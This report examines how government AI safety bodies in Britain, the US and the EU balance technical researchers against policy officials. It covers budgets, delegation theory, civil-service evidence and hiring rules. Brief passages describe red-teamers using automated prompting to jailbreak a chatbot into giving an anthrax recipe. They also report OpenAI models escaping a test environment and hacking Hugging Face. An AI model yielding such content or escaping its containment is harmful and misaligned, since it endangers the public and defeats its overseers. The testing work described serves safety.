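# Technical researchers and policy officials in government AI safety bodies: trade-offs and track record

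## What government AI safety bodies do and who works in them

A government AI safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI systems, advises government on their risks, or regulates the companies that build them. The three main ones are the AI Security Institute in Britain (the UK institute), a small center inside the US Commerce Department (the US center) and the European Commission's AI Office (the EU AI Office). Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Commission founded its office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to the New York Times's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

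Technical researchers and policy officials do most of the work in government AI safety bodies. Technical researchers are scientists and engineers who study, build or test AI systems. Policy officials are civil servants or political appointees who handle advice, negotiation, law and administration. Each body has to decide its staff mix, which means how many of each to employ and how to divide authority between them.

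Government AI safety bodies have to balance researchers, who can judge the technology, against officials, who can get those judgments acted on. A researcher can tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but may have no idea which minister could act on that finding, or under what law. An official may know whom to call but be unable to tell whether the finding is serious. A body with too few researchers has to take companies' word for what their systems can do, while one with too few officials may reach the right conclusions but have no effect.

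### Four jobs

Testing is the most technical of the jobs. The New York Times watched four researchers at the UK institute ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The researchers were a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Other tests measure what a model can do when it complies with requests. In one, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours it would usually take a skilled human hacker.

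Such work needs people who can write the attack software and people who know enough biology or chemistry to judge whether the recipe would work. Some also need access to secrets. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

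Officials help testing bodies get access to models. Neither the UK institute nor the US center has a legal right to examine a company's model. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models (the most capable models of the day). Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the UK institute had resumed testing by October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Resolving such a block is a job for ministers and diplomats rather than engineers.

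Writing voluntary standards requires both researchers and officials. A voluntary standard is an agreed way of measuring or securing a system, which companies adopt without legal compulsion. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled after the center's current name, puts standards near the top of the center's task list. Researchers have to identify what anyone can measure reliably. Officials have to keep rival companies involved and defend the text abroad. The center's listed tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and working for US dominance of international standards.

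Researchers can sometimes spread a common method without negotiation. The UK's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and researchers worldwide have adopted it, according to the institute's advertisement for a *Chief Research Officer* (2026). Numerical rules are harder to set. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who once worked at Google DeepMind, said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that putting a computing power threshold in the right place, for example, requires people who understand how companies train and deploy models.

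The UK institute exists mainly to advise ministers. DSIT said in its founding paper that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible similarly described its role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026). Its findings therefore have an effect only when others use them. Publishing quickly helps. The institute released its results on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and security experts cited them widely. Staff also need to be able to explain the findings. The advertisement for a Chief Research Officer asked for someone with a significant body of original research on frontier AI who could also give ministers and the national security community clear and timely advice,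 and few people have done both.

An adviser's place in government also matters, and the UK institute has moved. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT, which had housed the institute, and divided up its functions. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and the cabinet. The Cabinet Office is now the institute's parent, although the institute's website still named DSIT at the end of November.

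Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office enforces law. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, it supervises providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan explained in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

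Enforcement needs the widest range of staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited candidates for about 40 enforcement posts in 2027, in four profiles. Technology specialists build and run model evaluations and look for infringements. Legal officers investigate with them on the same case teams and help write guidelines and secondary legislation. Operations specialists sort incoming messages from companies, chase missed deadlines and prepare briefings, while paralegals keep case files and organise evidence.

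An incident in July 2026 shows why these bodies need lawyers. OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An engineer can reconstruct how they did it, but whether the EU AI Office could act was a legal question, because the AI Act generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release. Uuk (2026), summarising New York Times reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted that the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement.

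### The three main bodies

The bodies' budgets differ greatly. DSIT planned £66 million for the UK institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). The New York Times compared that $10 million with £360 million for the UK institute, but the larger sum must cover several years. In 2025, Transformer put the EU AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, citing the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, but did not say what period this covered.

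| Body | Founded | Parent | Budget | Staff | Legal powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | £60 million a year | About 200, over 100 of them technical | None; access by agreement |
| US center | Announced November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | "Tiny", in the words of ABC News | None; voluntary agreements |
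| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million, period not given | More than 140, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Can demand documents and model access; fines up to 3% of global turnover |

Published staff counts for Britain's AI Security Institute differ by a factor of more than two. Transformer reported around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. An advertisement for a Chief Research Officer the following month gave a figure of over 100 for technical staff alone, and other job adverts that month put the whole institute at about 200. The New York Times figure probably covers only technical staff. The institute also lists policy, operations and strategy teams, with people from the Prime Minister's office, the national security community and private companies.

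If the other counts are right, the technical share rose from a little over a third to about half in less than a year, mostly because the number of non-technical staff fell. The institute may instead have changed how it counts staff.

Differences in budget and legal powers complicate any comparison of staff. If the US center publishes less than the UK institute, the reason could be its budget, which is one-eighth the size, rather than its staff. Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office can compel a company to answer its questions, regardless of how skilled the staff are.

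### Why headcount does not measure the staff mix

The EU AI Office's staff total includes people who do not work on safety. In 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, and several of them exist to promote AI, for instance in robotics and health. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, had already complained in an opinion article for European Business Review that the staff count included work on international coordination and AI for societal good as well as the AI Act. Press reports also differ on the size of the enforcement team. Stan counted 36 people, while Fortune (2026) reported an additional 38.

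The word "technical" also covers a wide range of jobs. The Commission's profile for technology specialists includes engineers who train large models, security experts who attack them, auditors, project managers, social scientists who run surveys, and forecasters who study the economics of AI. All of these may be useful to a regulator, but a body could fill its technical posts from this list and still have nobody able to repeat the anthrax test. Some people don't fit well into either category. Jade Leung, for years one of the UK institute's most senior figures, was its Chief Technology Officer, but she had earlier led the governance team at OpenAI, a job closer to policy than to engineering.

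Even a perfect count of staff would not show who has authority. A hundred researchers led by an official with no technical training are a different organisation from the same hundred led by a scientist. Answering four questions gives a more accurate picture of the staff mix.

The EU AI Office's safety unit had technical staff but no head for about eighteen months. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in 2024, had called for scientists in both posts and cited the US center, which had quickly hired the researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety.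 At the UK institute, the research chief is co-leader with the Director, according to the institute's advertisement.

On paper, the UK institute's research chief decides on technical focus areas, but ministers set the limits. When the technology secretary replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, he told Parliament that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. That account fits poorly with DSIT's founding paper, which had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for early tests. In the United States, NIST's task list directs the center towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and towards the AI systems of foreign adversaries.

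The UK institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies, the New York Times reported. The US center stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News.

Jade Leung was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), so the institute's research staff had an unusually short route to the top of government. The institute's two Directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, have written to the Prime Minister directly (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

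Relations with Parliament went less smoothly. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to the institute's Director, that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members were away. In Brussels, operations specialists will handle much of the daily contact with companies, so the person who asks an AI developer for a late document may be neither an engineer nor a lawyer.

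## What theory and data say about experts and administrators

A person responsible for a decision often knows less about it than an expert does. They can ask the expert for advice and then decide, or let the expert decide. Economists have studied this choice with a simple mathematical model since the 1980s, and political scientists have compared how public programmes perform under different kinds of leader. Government AI safety bodies are too few and too new for statistical comparisons, so the evidence comes from hospitals, tax forecasts and ordinary federal programmes, and some of it applies to these bodies better than the rest.

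### When to let an expert decide

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, a minister has to choose a number between 0 and 1. The number could stand for how strict a company's safeguards must be, with 0 for no safeguards and 1 for the strictest available. The minister does not know which number is right for the circumstances, and every number is equally likely. An expert knows which number is right for the minister but would prefer one that is higher by an amount b. This amount is called his bias, and it reflects a difference in aims rather than error or prejudice. A researcher who worries about AI more than the minister does would have a positive b.

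The minister's loss is the square of the gap between the number chosen and the right one, so large mistakes count far more than small ones. If she decides without advice, her best choice is 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she lets the expert decide, the result is always too high by b, and she loses b². She therefore does better by letting him decide whenever b is below about 0.289, which is more than a quarter of the whole range.

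The minister cannot get a precise answer by asking the expert and correcting for his bias. Suppose b is 0.1 and the right number is 0.4, so the expert wants 0.5. If he expects her to subtract 0.1 from his answer, he reports 0.6. If he expects her to subtract 0.2, he reports 0.7. Because he can offset any such correction, she can believe only vague reports. Crawford and Sobel proved that, in equilibrium, the expert divides the range into intervals and in effect tells the minister only which interval contains the right number.

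With b at 0.1 there can be at most two intervals, "low" and "high", and the line between them falls at 0.3. The minister chooses 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, when she hears "low", and 0.65, the middle of the upper one, when she hears "high". An expert who knows the right number is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so he has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 he prefers to say "low", and above it "high". The line could not be at 0.5, because the two messages would then lead to 0.25 and 0.75, and an expert who knew the right number was 0.45 would want 0.55 and say "high".

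The minister's average loss on this advice is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Advice has cut her loss by more than half, but letting the expert decide would cut it to 0.01. The same arithmetic gives these average losses for other values of b:

| Expert's bias (b) | Minister decides without advice | Minister decides on advice | Expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
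| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 |

Once b reaches 0.25, the expert's advice carries no information, but until b reaches 0.289 the minister would still do better to let him decide than to decide herself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) extends this comparison to a more general rule that a minister should delegate when the conflict between her aims and the expert's is small relative to her own uncertainty.

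Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the minister worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who fears a veto has a reason to propose what the minister will accept instead of what the facts support. Limits that the minister sets in advance do less harm. If she forbids any number above 0.9 in the worked example, the expert follows his own preference up to that point, and her loss falls from 0.01 to about 0.0087. The UK institute's arrangement is closer to a cap than to a veto, because the research chief chooses technical focus areas within limits that ministers set.

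### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the expert is never wrong. Suppose instead that he shares the minister's aims exactly, but his estimates typically miss by 0.3 either way and he makes no allowance for it. Letting him decide would then produce a loss of 0.09, which is worse than the loss from the minister's blind choice of 0.5. In a young field such errors matter more than bias, because a researcher can be the best available expert on what AI systems will do and still predict it poorly.

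The minister in the model cannot check anything. If her own staff could estimate the right number with a typical error of 0.05, she would lose only 0.0025 by relying on them, a quarter of what she would lose by relying on the expert with a bias of 0.1. Even a few technically competent people on the minister's side can therefore change which arrangement is best. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) list among the exceptions to Dessein's result cases where the expert knows only part of the picture or the person in charge has information of her own. Advice can beat delegation in these cases, and also when she is unsure how far the expert's aims differ from hers, which is probably the usual situation.

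Many government decisions are also yes or no, such as whether to open an investigation. *Accept or Reject* shows that in such decisions, a principal with no information of her own gets the same outcome whether she takes an expert's advice or delegates the decision to him. The expert recommends "yes" whenever the project is good enough for him, and she can do no better than agree. A more biased expert gets more bad projects through under either arrangement. Formal authority therefore matters less for yes-or-no decisions than the worked example implies, and an adviser without legal powers may in practice decide a good deal.

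Advice in government also tends to pass through several people. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* adds a senior official between the minister and a better-informed junior. If the senior's bias is opposite to the junior's, the senior can filter the information so that the junior can more safely be candid. For some levels of disagreement, the minister then does better with this filtered advice than by delegating. The result depends on the opposite biases, so it doesn't justify layers of management in general. But it suggests that a cautious official above an alarmed researcher, or the reverse, might be useful for reasons other than administrative skill.

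Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested whether managers would keep a decision or delegate it, using 466 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each manager had to pick one of three projects, and only the worker paired with that manager knew the circumstances. In most of the possible circumstances, both earned most from the same project, but in one they wanted opposite projects. The experimenters set the chance of that conflict at 25%, 40% or 60%. The manager could decide after hearing a message from the worker or let the worker choose, and could rule out some projects before handing over the choice.

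Managers kept the decision 63% of the time when conflict was least likely and 71% when it was most likely, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who delegated set tighter limits when conflict was more likely. They allowed the worker an average of 2.7 of the three projects when it was least likely and 1.6 when it was most likely. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's. When interests clashed, they usually lied, and only 2% to 12% of their messages admitted the conflict or withheld guidance.

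Managers earned significantly more from advice than from delegation at the middle level of conflict, but the difference was not significant at the other two levels. When conflict was most likely, managers did worse under both arrangements than if they had ignored the worker and always picked the same safe project. However, the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round, so a worker who lied did not have to face the same manager in the next one. A chief scientist who misleads a minister has to keep working with that minister, which should make real advice more honest than advice in the laboratory.

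### Why expertise comes with commitments

All these models assume that somebody already has the knowledge. But governments first have to persuade people to acquire it, and Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked in *Slackers and Zealots* which officials would do so. Their model has a legislature, an official and two periods. The legislature sets the official's discretion, meaning how far he may move policy from its default. The official decides whether to spend effort learning the subject, makes policy within his limits, and then either tries to stay for the second period or leaves for a better-paid job. Some officials, called zealots, care what policy achieves, while the others, called slackers, care only about pay and effort. The legislature cannot tell them apart in advance and cannot pay a bonus for expertise.

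Slackers never learn the subject. They intend to leave for higher pay, and knowledge of how a particular agency works is worth little outside it. Offering them more discretion makes no difference, because they have no use for it. Zealots do value discretion, and it can make up for a lower salary. A zealot who has learned the job will want to stay if

V > (w − r) + zc

where V is the improvement in policy, as the zealot sees it, from staying on with more discretion instead of handing over to a newcomer. The outside salary is w and the government salary is r, so the first term on the right is the pay that the zealot gives up. The cost of learning the job is c, and z is the share of zealots among possible replacements. The last term reflects a temptation to let others do the work: when zealots are common, one of them can leave and expect that another will take over and learn the job.

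The model has only two stable outcomes. In one, nobody learns anything, everyone leaves after the first period and the legislature grants no discretion. In the other, zealots learn the subject and stay, and the legislature gives them discretion. Gailmard and Patty call the second outcome "politicized competence". Earlier writers on public administration had hoped for "neutral competence", an expert staff that would carry out any government's policies with equal skill. In the model, that is possible only if the experts happen to want the same policies as the legislature. Otherwise, a legislature that wants expertise has to accept the experts' policy commitments too.

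Politicized competence may also fail to develop. Officials will not invest in learning if they expect to lose their jobs soon, if outside pay is too far above government pay, or if the subject takes too much effort to master. Strong disagreement over policy gives zealots more reason to learn, since they dislike what would happen without them, but it also makes the legislature less willing to grant them discretion. When the disagreement is large enough, the second effect outweighs the first, and the legislature prefers to do without expertise.

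This result explains where b in the delegation model comes from. The people willing to master a subject on government pay are mostly those with strong views about it. Researchers who turn down an AI company's salary to test its models for the state are likely to worry about AI more than the average minister does, and that worry is a large part of why they are available.

Gailmard and Patty's result depends on at least some expertise being useful only in the job, but much of what an AI researcher knows is useful anywhere. Someone who can break through a chatbot's safeguards can do so for a company, a university or a government, and the labour market already rewards people for learning how. A government body can hire that skill ready-made, but its staff have to learn on the job about its own law, classified threats, and which department will act on a finding. In the model, people acquire such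 knowledge only if they expect to stay and to have a say. One would therefore expect a body staffed by researchers on short contracts to understand the technology well but know little about the government around it.

The model also assumes that learning the job does not raise an official's outside salary by much. That is doubtful in AI, where a few years of government testing may make a researcher more valuable to the companies. If so, people with no interest in policy would also have a reason to become experts, and they would then leave. Raising pay has a different drawback in the model, because a salary that beats outside offers keeps the slackers as well as the zealots. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this work and concluded that agencies whose expertise is valuable in the private sector need quite different rules on pay and promotion from agencies whose expertise has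 little value there. AI safety bodies are an extreme example of the first kind.

### Appointees and career managers

The best-known data come from the United States, where political appointees run many agencies and career civil servants run others. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, used scores from 0 to 100 that the Bush administration's budget office had given to 614 federal programmes. Half of each score depended on results and the rest on the programme's purpose, planning and management. Lewis matched the programmes to the 245 bureau heads responsible for them and collected their biographies.

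| | Career managers | Appointees in the senior civil service | Senate-confirmed appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average programme score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Average time in post | 38 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |

Because appointees might run harder programmes, Lewis compared programmes of the same type and similar budgets, and allowed for features of the bureau and the politics when Congress created the programme. Programmes run by career managers still scored 5 to 6 points higher, a modest gap but enough to lift a programme from the 90th percentile to the 95th.

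Experience in the bureau and time in post seemed to explain the gap. Programmes scored roughly 4 to 6 points higher when the head had previously worked in the bureau, and 2 to 2.5 points higher for every ten extra months in post, until the benefit ran out after seven to ten years. Appointees' advantages in private-sector management and higher degrees had no measurable effect on the total score. Past work in Congress or the White House did add 13 or 14 points to one part of the assessment, which rated whether the programme had a clear and defensible purpose. This suggests that political experience is more useful for deciding what a programme is for than for running it.

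The finding has weak points, several of which Lewis reported. The budget office also gave each programme a grade in words, from "ineffective" to "effective", and the gap between appointees and careerists on those grades was no longer statistically significant once Lewis added all the controls. The effects of experience and time in post shrank when he compared programmes within the same department. The scores came from questionnaires that agencies and budget officials filled in together, so they may partly measure skill at filling in questionnaires. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* (Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan, 2012) examined how political distance from the administration affected the time and effort that agencies put into the exercise. If anything, political favouritism should have helped the president's appointees, which makes their lower scores more convincing.

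Later work narrowed the finding. Nick Gallo and David Lewis studied 1,016 programmes and found that those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career managers, according to the abstract in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013). How a government selects outsiders therefore matters, as well as how many it selects. According to a research summary from the Center for Effective Government, appointee-run programmes also do worse on a range of other measures, partly because of frequent vacancies. A vacancy at the top can do damage whoever eventually fills it, as may have happened in the EU AI Office's safety unit during its eighteen months without a head.

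None of this work compares researchers with officials. Lewis compared career managers with political appointees, and his results only partly support the idea that scientists should lead. Familiarity with a particular bureau helped, but a doctorate made no detectable difference, though the doctorates in his data could be in any subject. A well-known researcher who arrives from an AI company knows the field as a career specialist would, but is as new to the bureau as an appointee and may leave as soon.

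Another difficulty is that the programmes under career managers in Lewis's data were much larger, with an average budget of $411 million, about forty times that of the US center. Many of them also handed out grants or delivered services. Nobody can have long experience of a bureau that is only three years old. The benefit of longer time in post should carry over better, because the departure of a head after eighteen months harms a small body at least as much as a large one.

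### Experts in charge

Hospitals offer a more direct comparison, since some are run by doctors and others by professional managers. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) compared the 100 hospitals that a national magazine ranked highest in each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. In all three fields, hospitals run by doctors had quality scores roughly a quarter higher. Doctors who run hospitals may understand the work better, or find it easier to recruit and persuade other doctors.

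Goodall's study compared hospitals at a single point in time, so it cannot show that physician leaders caused the higher scores. Excellent hospitals may prefer to appoint doctors, or may attract doctors who want to lead. The sample contained only highly ranked hospitals, so it provides no evidence about how physicians do at running failing ones. The magazine's scores also depended partly on hospitals' reputations among doctors, who may think better of a hospital if a doctor runs it.

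The hospital comparison best fits an AI safety body's testing work. A research head who can judge an experiment and whose name attracts good applicants should help a testing team for the same reasons that a physician might help a hospital. The comparison fits advisory work less well, because a hospital's main product is treatment, which physicians provide, while an adviser's job is to help a minister make better decisions. The hospital data contain no evidence that expert leaders are good at that. Physicians who become chief executives have also usually spent years managing departments, while an AI researcher may go straight from a laboratory to running a public body.

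Tax forecasting is closer to the daily work of a small analytic body, and its forecasts can eventually be checked against actual revenue. Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2006) compared revenue forecasts across American states. According to Lewis's summary, agencies forecast most accurately when a political appointee directed career staff, or a career director led staff whom the government could dismiss at will. Agencies with the same kind of person at both levels did worse. The mix probably helps because appointees bring outside pressure and career staff remember earlier mistakes, so each group corrects the other's habits.

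Other studies that Lewis cites found no such effect in Washington, where an agency's design made no difference to the accuracy of its current-year forecasts. The state result also concerns job security and appointment, and bears only indirectly on scientific training. It is still the only evidence here on how staff and leaders work in combination, and it counts against recruiting both from the same source, whether the AI industry or the civil service.

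## Hiring and keeping technical researchers on government pay

Governments usually have to hire AI researchers through the same system they use for career civil servants. Each job's grade limits its salary, and the law normally requires an open competition. The winner must then meet a nationality rule and pass security checks before starting work. AI companies pay far more and hire faster, so a government can lose a good candidate at any of these steps.

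The UK institute (AISI in its job advertisements) has loosened several of the steps for technical staff. The table below draws on those advertisements and on AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

| Step | Technical posts | Non-technical posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | For example, £44,620 for a pay specialist and £81,000 to £117,800 for a deputy director |
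| Selection | CV and short statement, one or two skills tests, two to four interviews | CV, two to four interviews, sometimes a presentation or task |
| Nationality | Almost any, with visa sponsorship, though not in every recruitment campaign | British and Commonwealth citizens, people with settled status and some others |
| Security | Baseline check, with a strong preference for people eligible for counter-terrorist clearance | Varies; the deputy director had to hold a higher clearance before applying |

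### Pay

AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for researchers that was still on the institute's job board in October 2026, gives the full technical pay scale. The lowest grade, Level 3, pays £65,000 to £75,000, and the highest, Level 7, pays £145,000. Only senior leaders can earn more. Each salary combines a base of £39,850 to £74,605 with a "technical allowance", which makes up 39% to 50% of the total. The allowance lets the institute pay engineers up to twice the base rate without creating a management job for them. It doesn't increase their pension contributions, because the employer contributes 28.97% of base salary only. At Level 7 that is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the same percentage applied to the whole salary.

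The pay scale has hardly changed since the institute opened. Its first advertisements offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to The Stack. DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) advertised £65,000 to £135,000 for Levels 3 to 6, the same range as in 2026. At the bottom of Level 3, the base salary rose by £4,130 over those two years but the allowance fell by the same amount, so a recruit in 2026 earned the same cash as one in 2024, despite inflation.

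No allowance on this scale could match pay at the AI companies. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages, and put the £145,000 limit at about $195,000. Even if "multimillion" means only $2 million a year, a researcher on the top salary gives up about $3.6 million over two years. Most engineers could not get such offers and would lose less. But a government that tries to hire researchers who could get them will mostly attract people with strong reasons of their own for joining, as Gailmard and Patty's model predicts.

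Within the institute, researchers earn far more than officials. AISI offered £44,620 for a pay and reward lead, whose work would include the technical allowance and staff retention. A Level 4 researcher's base salary is only £2,735 higher, but the allowance roughly doubles it. The table uses the lowest advertised salary for each job and adds the employer's pension contribution.

| Job | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer pension | Total |
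|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and reward lead | £44,620 | None | £12,926 | £57,546 |
| Level 4 researcher | £47,355 | £37,645 | £13,719 | £98,719 |
| Deputy director for talent and operations | £81,000 | None | £23,465 | £104,465 |
| Level 7 researcher | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 | £166,613 |

AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* role offered a starting package only 6% above that of a Level 4 researcher, one step from the bottom of the technical scale. The deputy director runs recruitment, finance and security engineering and sits on the institute's executive committee.

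### Open competition and Class Approvals

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the British civil service to appoint people on merit, after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule. Section 12 of the Act allows it to exempt a post when the needs of the civil service justify it, or when the government takes part in an employment scheme alongside other major employers. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds of exemption, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills.

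Departments can make most temporary appointments on their own authority, but they need the Commission's approval when the salary reaches the minimum for Senior Civil Service pay band 2, the director grade. Some of the institute's research and software engineers earn that much. A salary high enough to attract a researcher can therefore add an approval step to hiring.

In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission. The institute's candidates were used to getting from application to onboarding in about a week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission agreed to pilot "Class Approvals", which give a department a set number of exemptions in advance for a particular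 kind of job. The department can then choose people and make offers without sending the Commission a separate case for each one.

The Commission limited the pilot to a small number of recruits in specified types of role. Candidates had to pass multiple technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report regularly on how it used the exemptions. The Commission also publishes the names of people who join this way at or above pay band 2. As the institute improved its procedures and reporting, the Commission allowed DSIT more exemptions, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations. It issued ten class approvals across government in 2024–25, according to its annual report (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

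The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 33 people appointed by exemption from April to September 2025. Of these, 15 joined the UK institute on temporary appointments of 24 months. They included research engineers, a head of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended) and a chief information security officer. The other 18 were secondees, most of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator. The list leaves out anyone below the pay threshold and anyone whose name is confidential, so the institute probably hired more than 15 people by exemption.

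It is unclear how much difference Class Approvals made. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries, but its linked source is the Commission's own article. That article gives no hiring times from before or after the change, and both organisations had an interest in calling the pilot a success.

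The institute's growth does not settle the question either. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and early February 2024, about seven a month, according to AISI's progress reports. Its technical staff then grew by about four a month, from just over 30 in May 2024 to about 90 in August 2025. Hiring may have slowed because the most willing candidates had already joined, and the second figure doesn't count recruits who replaced leavers. Still, the institute could evidently hire quickly before the new system had much time to work. The argument for Class Approvals is that they let it keep hiring quickly within the rules.

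### Nationality and security vetting

Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, is American. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. An American policy analyst would normally need a right to settle in Britain or some other qualifying status, so the institute has a much smaller pool of candidates for policy jobs.

The exemption does not cover every technical job. AISI's *Workstream Lead* advertised posts running research teams on £125,000 to £135,000, through an ordinary open competition with the standard nationality rules and no visa sponsorship. A foreign researcher might therefore be eligible for a job in one recruitment campaign but not for a similar job in another.

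Security vetting is harder to relax. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and a baseline check. Counter-terrorist clearance and the more thorough Security Check usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the even stricter Developed Vetting usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco on a 24-month contract would typically not qualify for a Security Check until the contract was ending. This weakens DSIT's case for testing inside government, which depends on researchers having access to secret knowledge. The institute can give uncleared recruits other work, but those with the most recent experience of AI companies abroad may be unable to see the classified material.

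Some official posts are open only to people who already hold a security clearance. Applicants for the deputy director job needed an active Security Check, which limited the field largely to people who had worked in or for government. The institute wanted a leader who understood technology companies, but operations managers at those companies would rarely have had the clearance to apply.

### Special routes in Washington and Brussels

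American agencies can also bypass normal hiring. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and preference for veterans when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets academics work in a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four, while remaining employees of their universities. The US center planned to combine federal hiring with guest researcher posts and nonprofit collaborations, according to *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026). It was looking for software engineers, AI scientists, biologists and cybersecurity experts to work in San Francisco and Washington.

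NIST has its own pay bands, which give managers some freedom over starting salaries. Most of its staff still come under the general federal ceiling, which was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly the same as the British limit of £145,000. The two countries differ in how many researchers they can afford. The US center's entire $10 million would pay about 51 people at the ceiling, with nothing left for pensions, computing or rent. Guest researchers can help the center do more on the same budget, but they take what they have learned back to their own employers. Federal agencies can easily dismiss permanent recruits in their first year or two, and NIST's newest staff faced that threat in February 2025.

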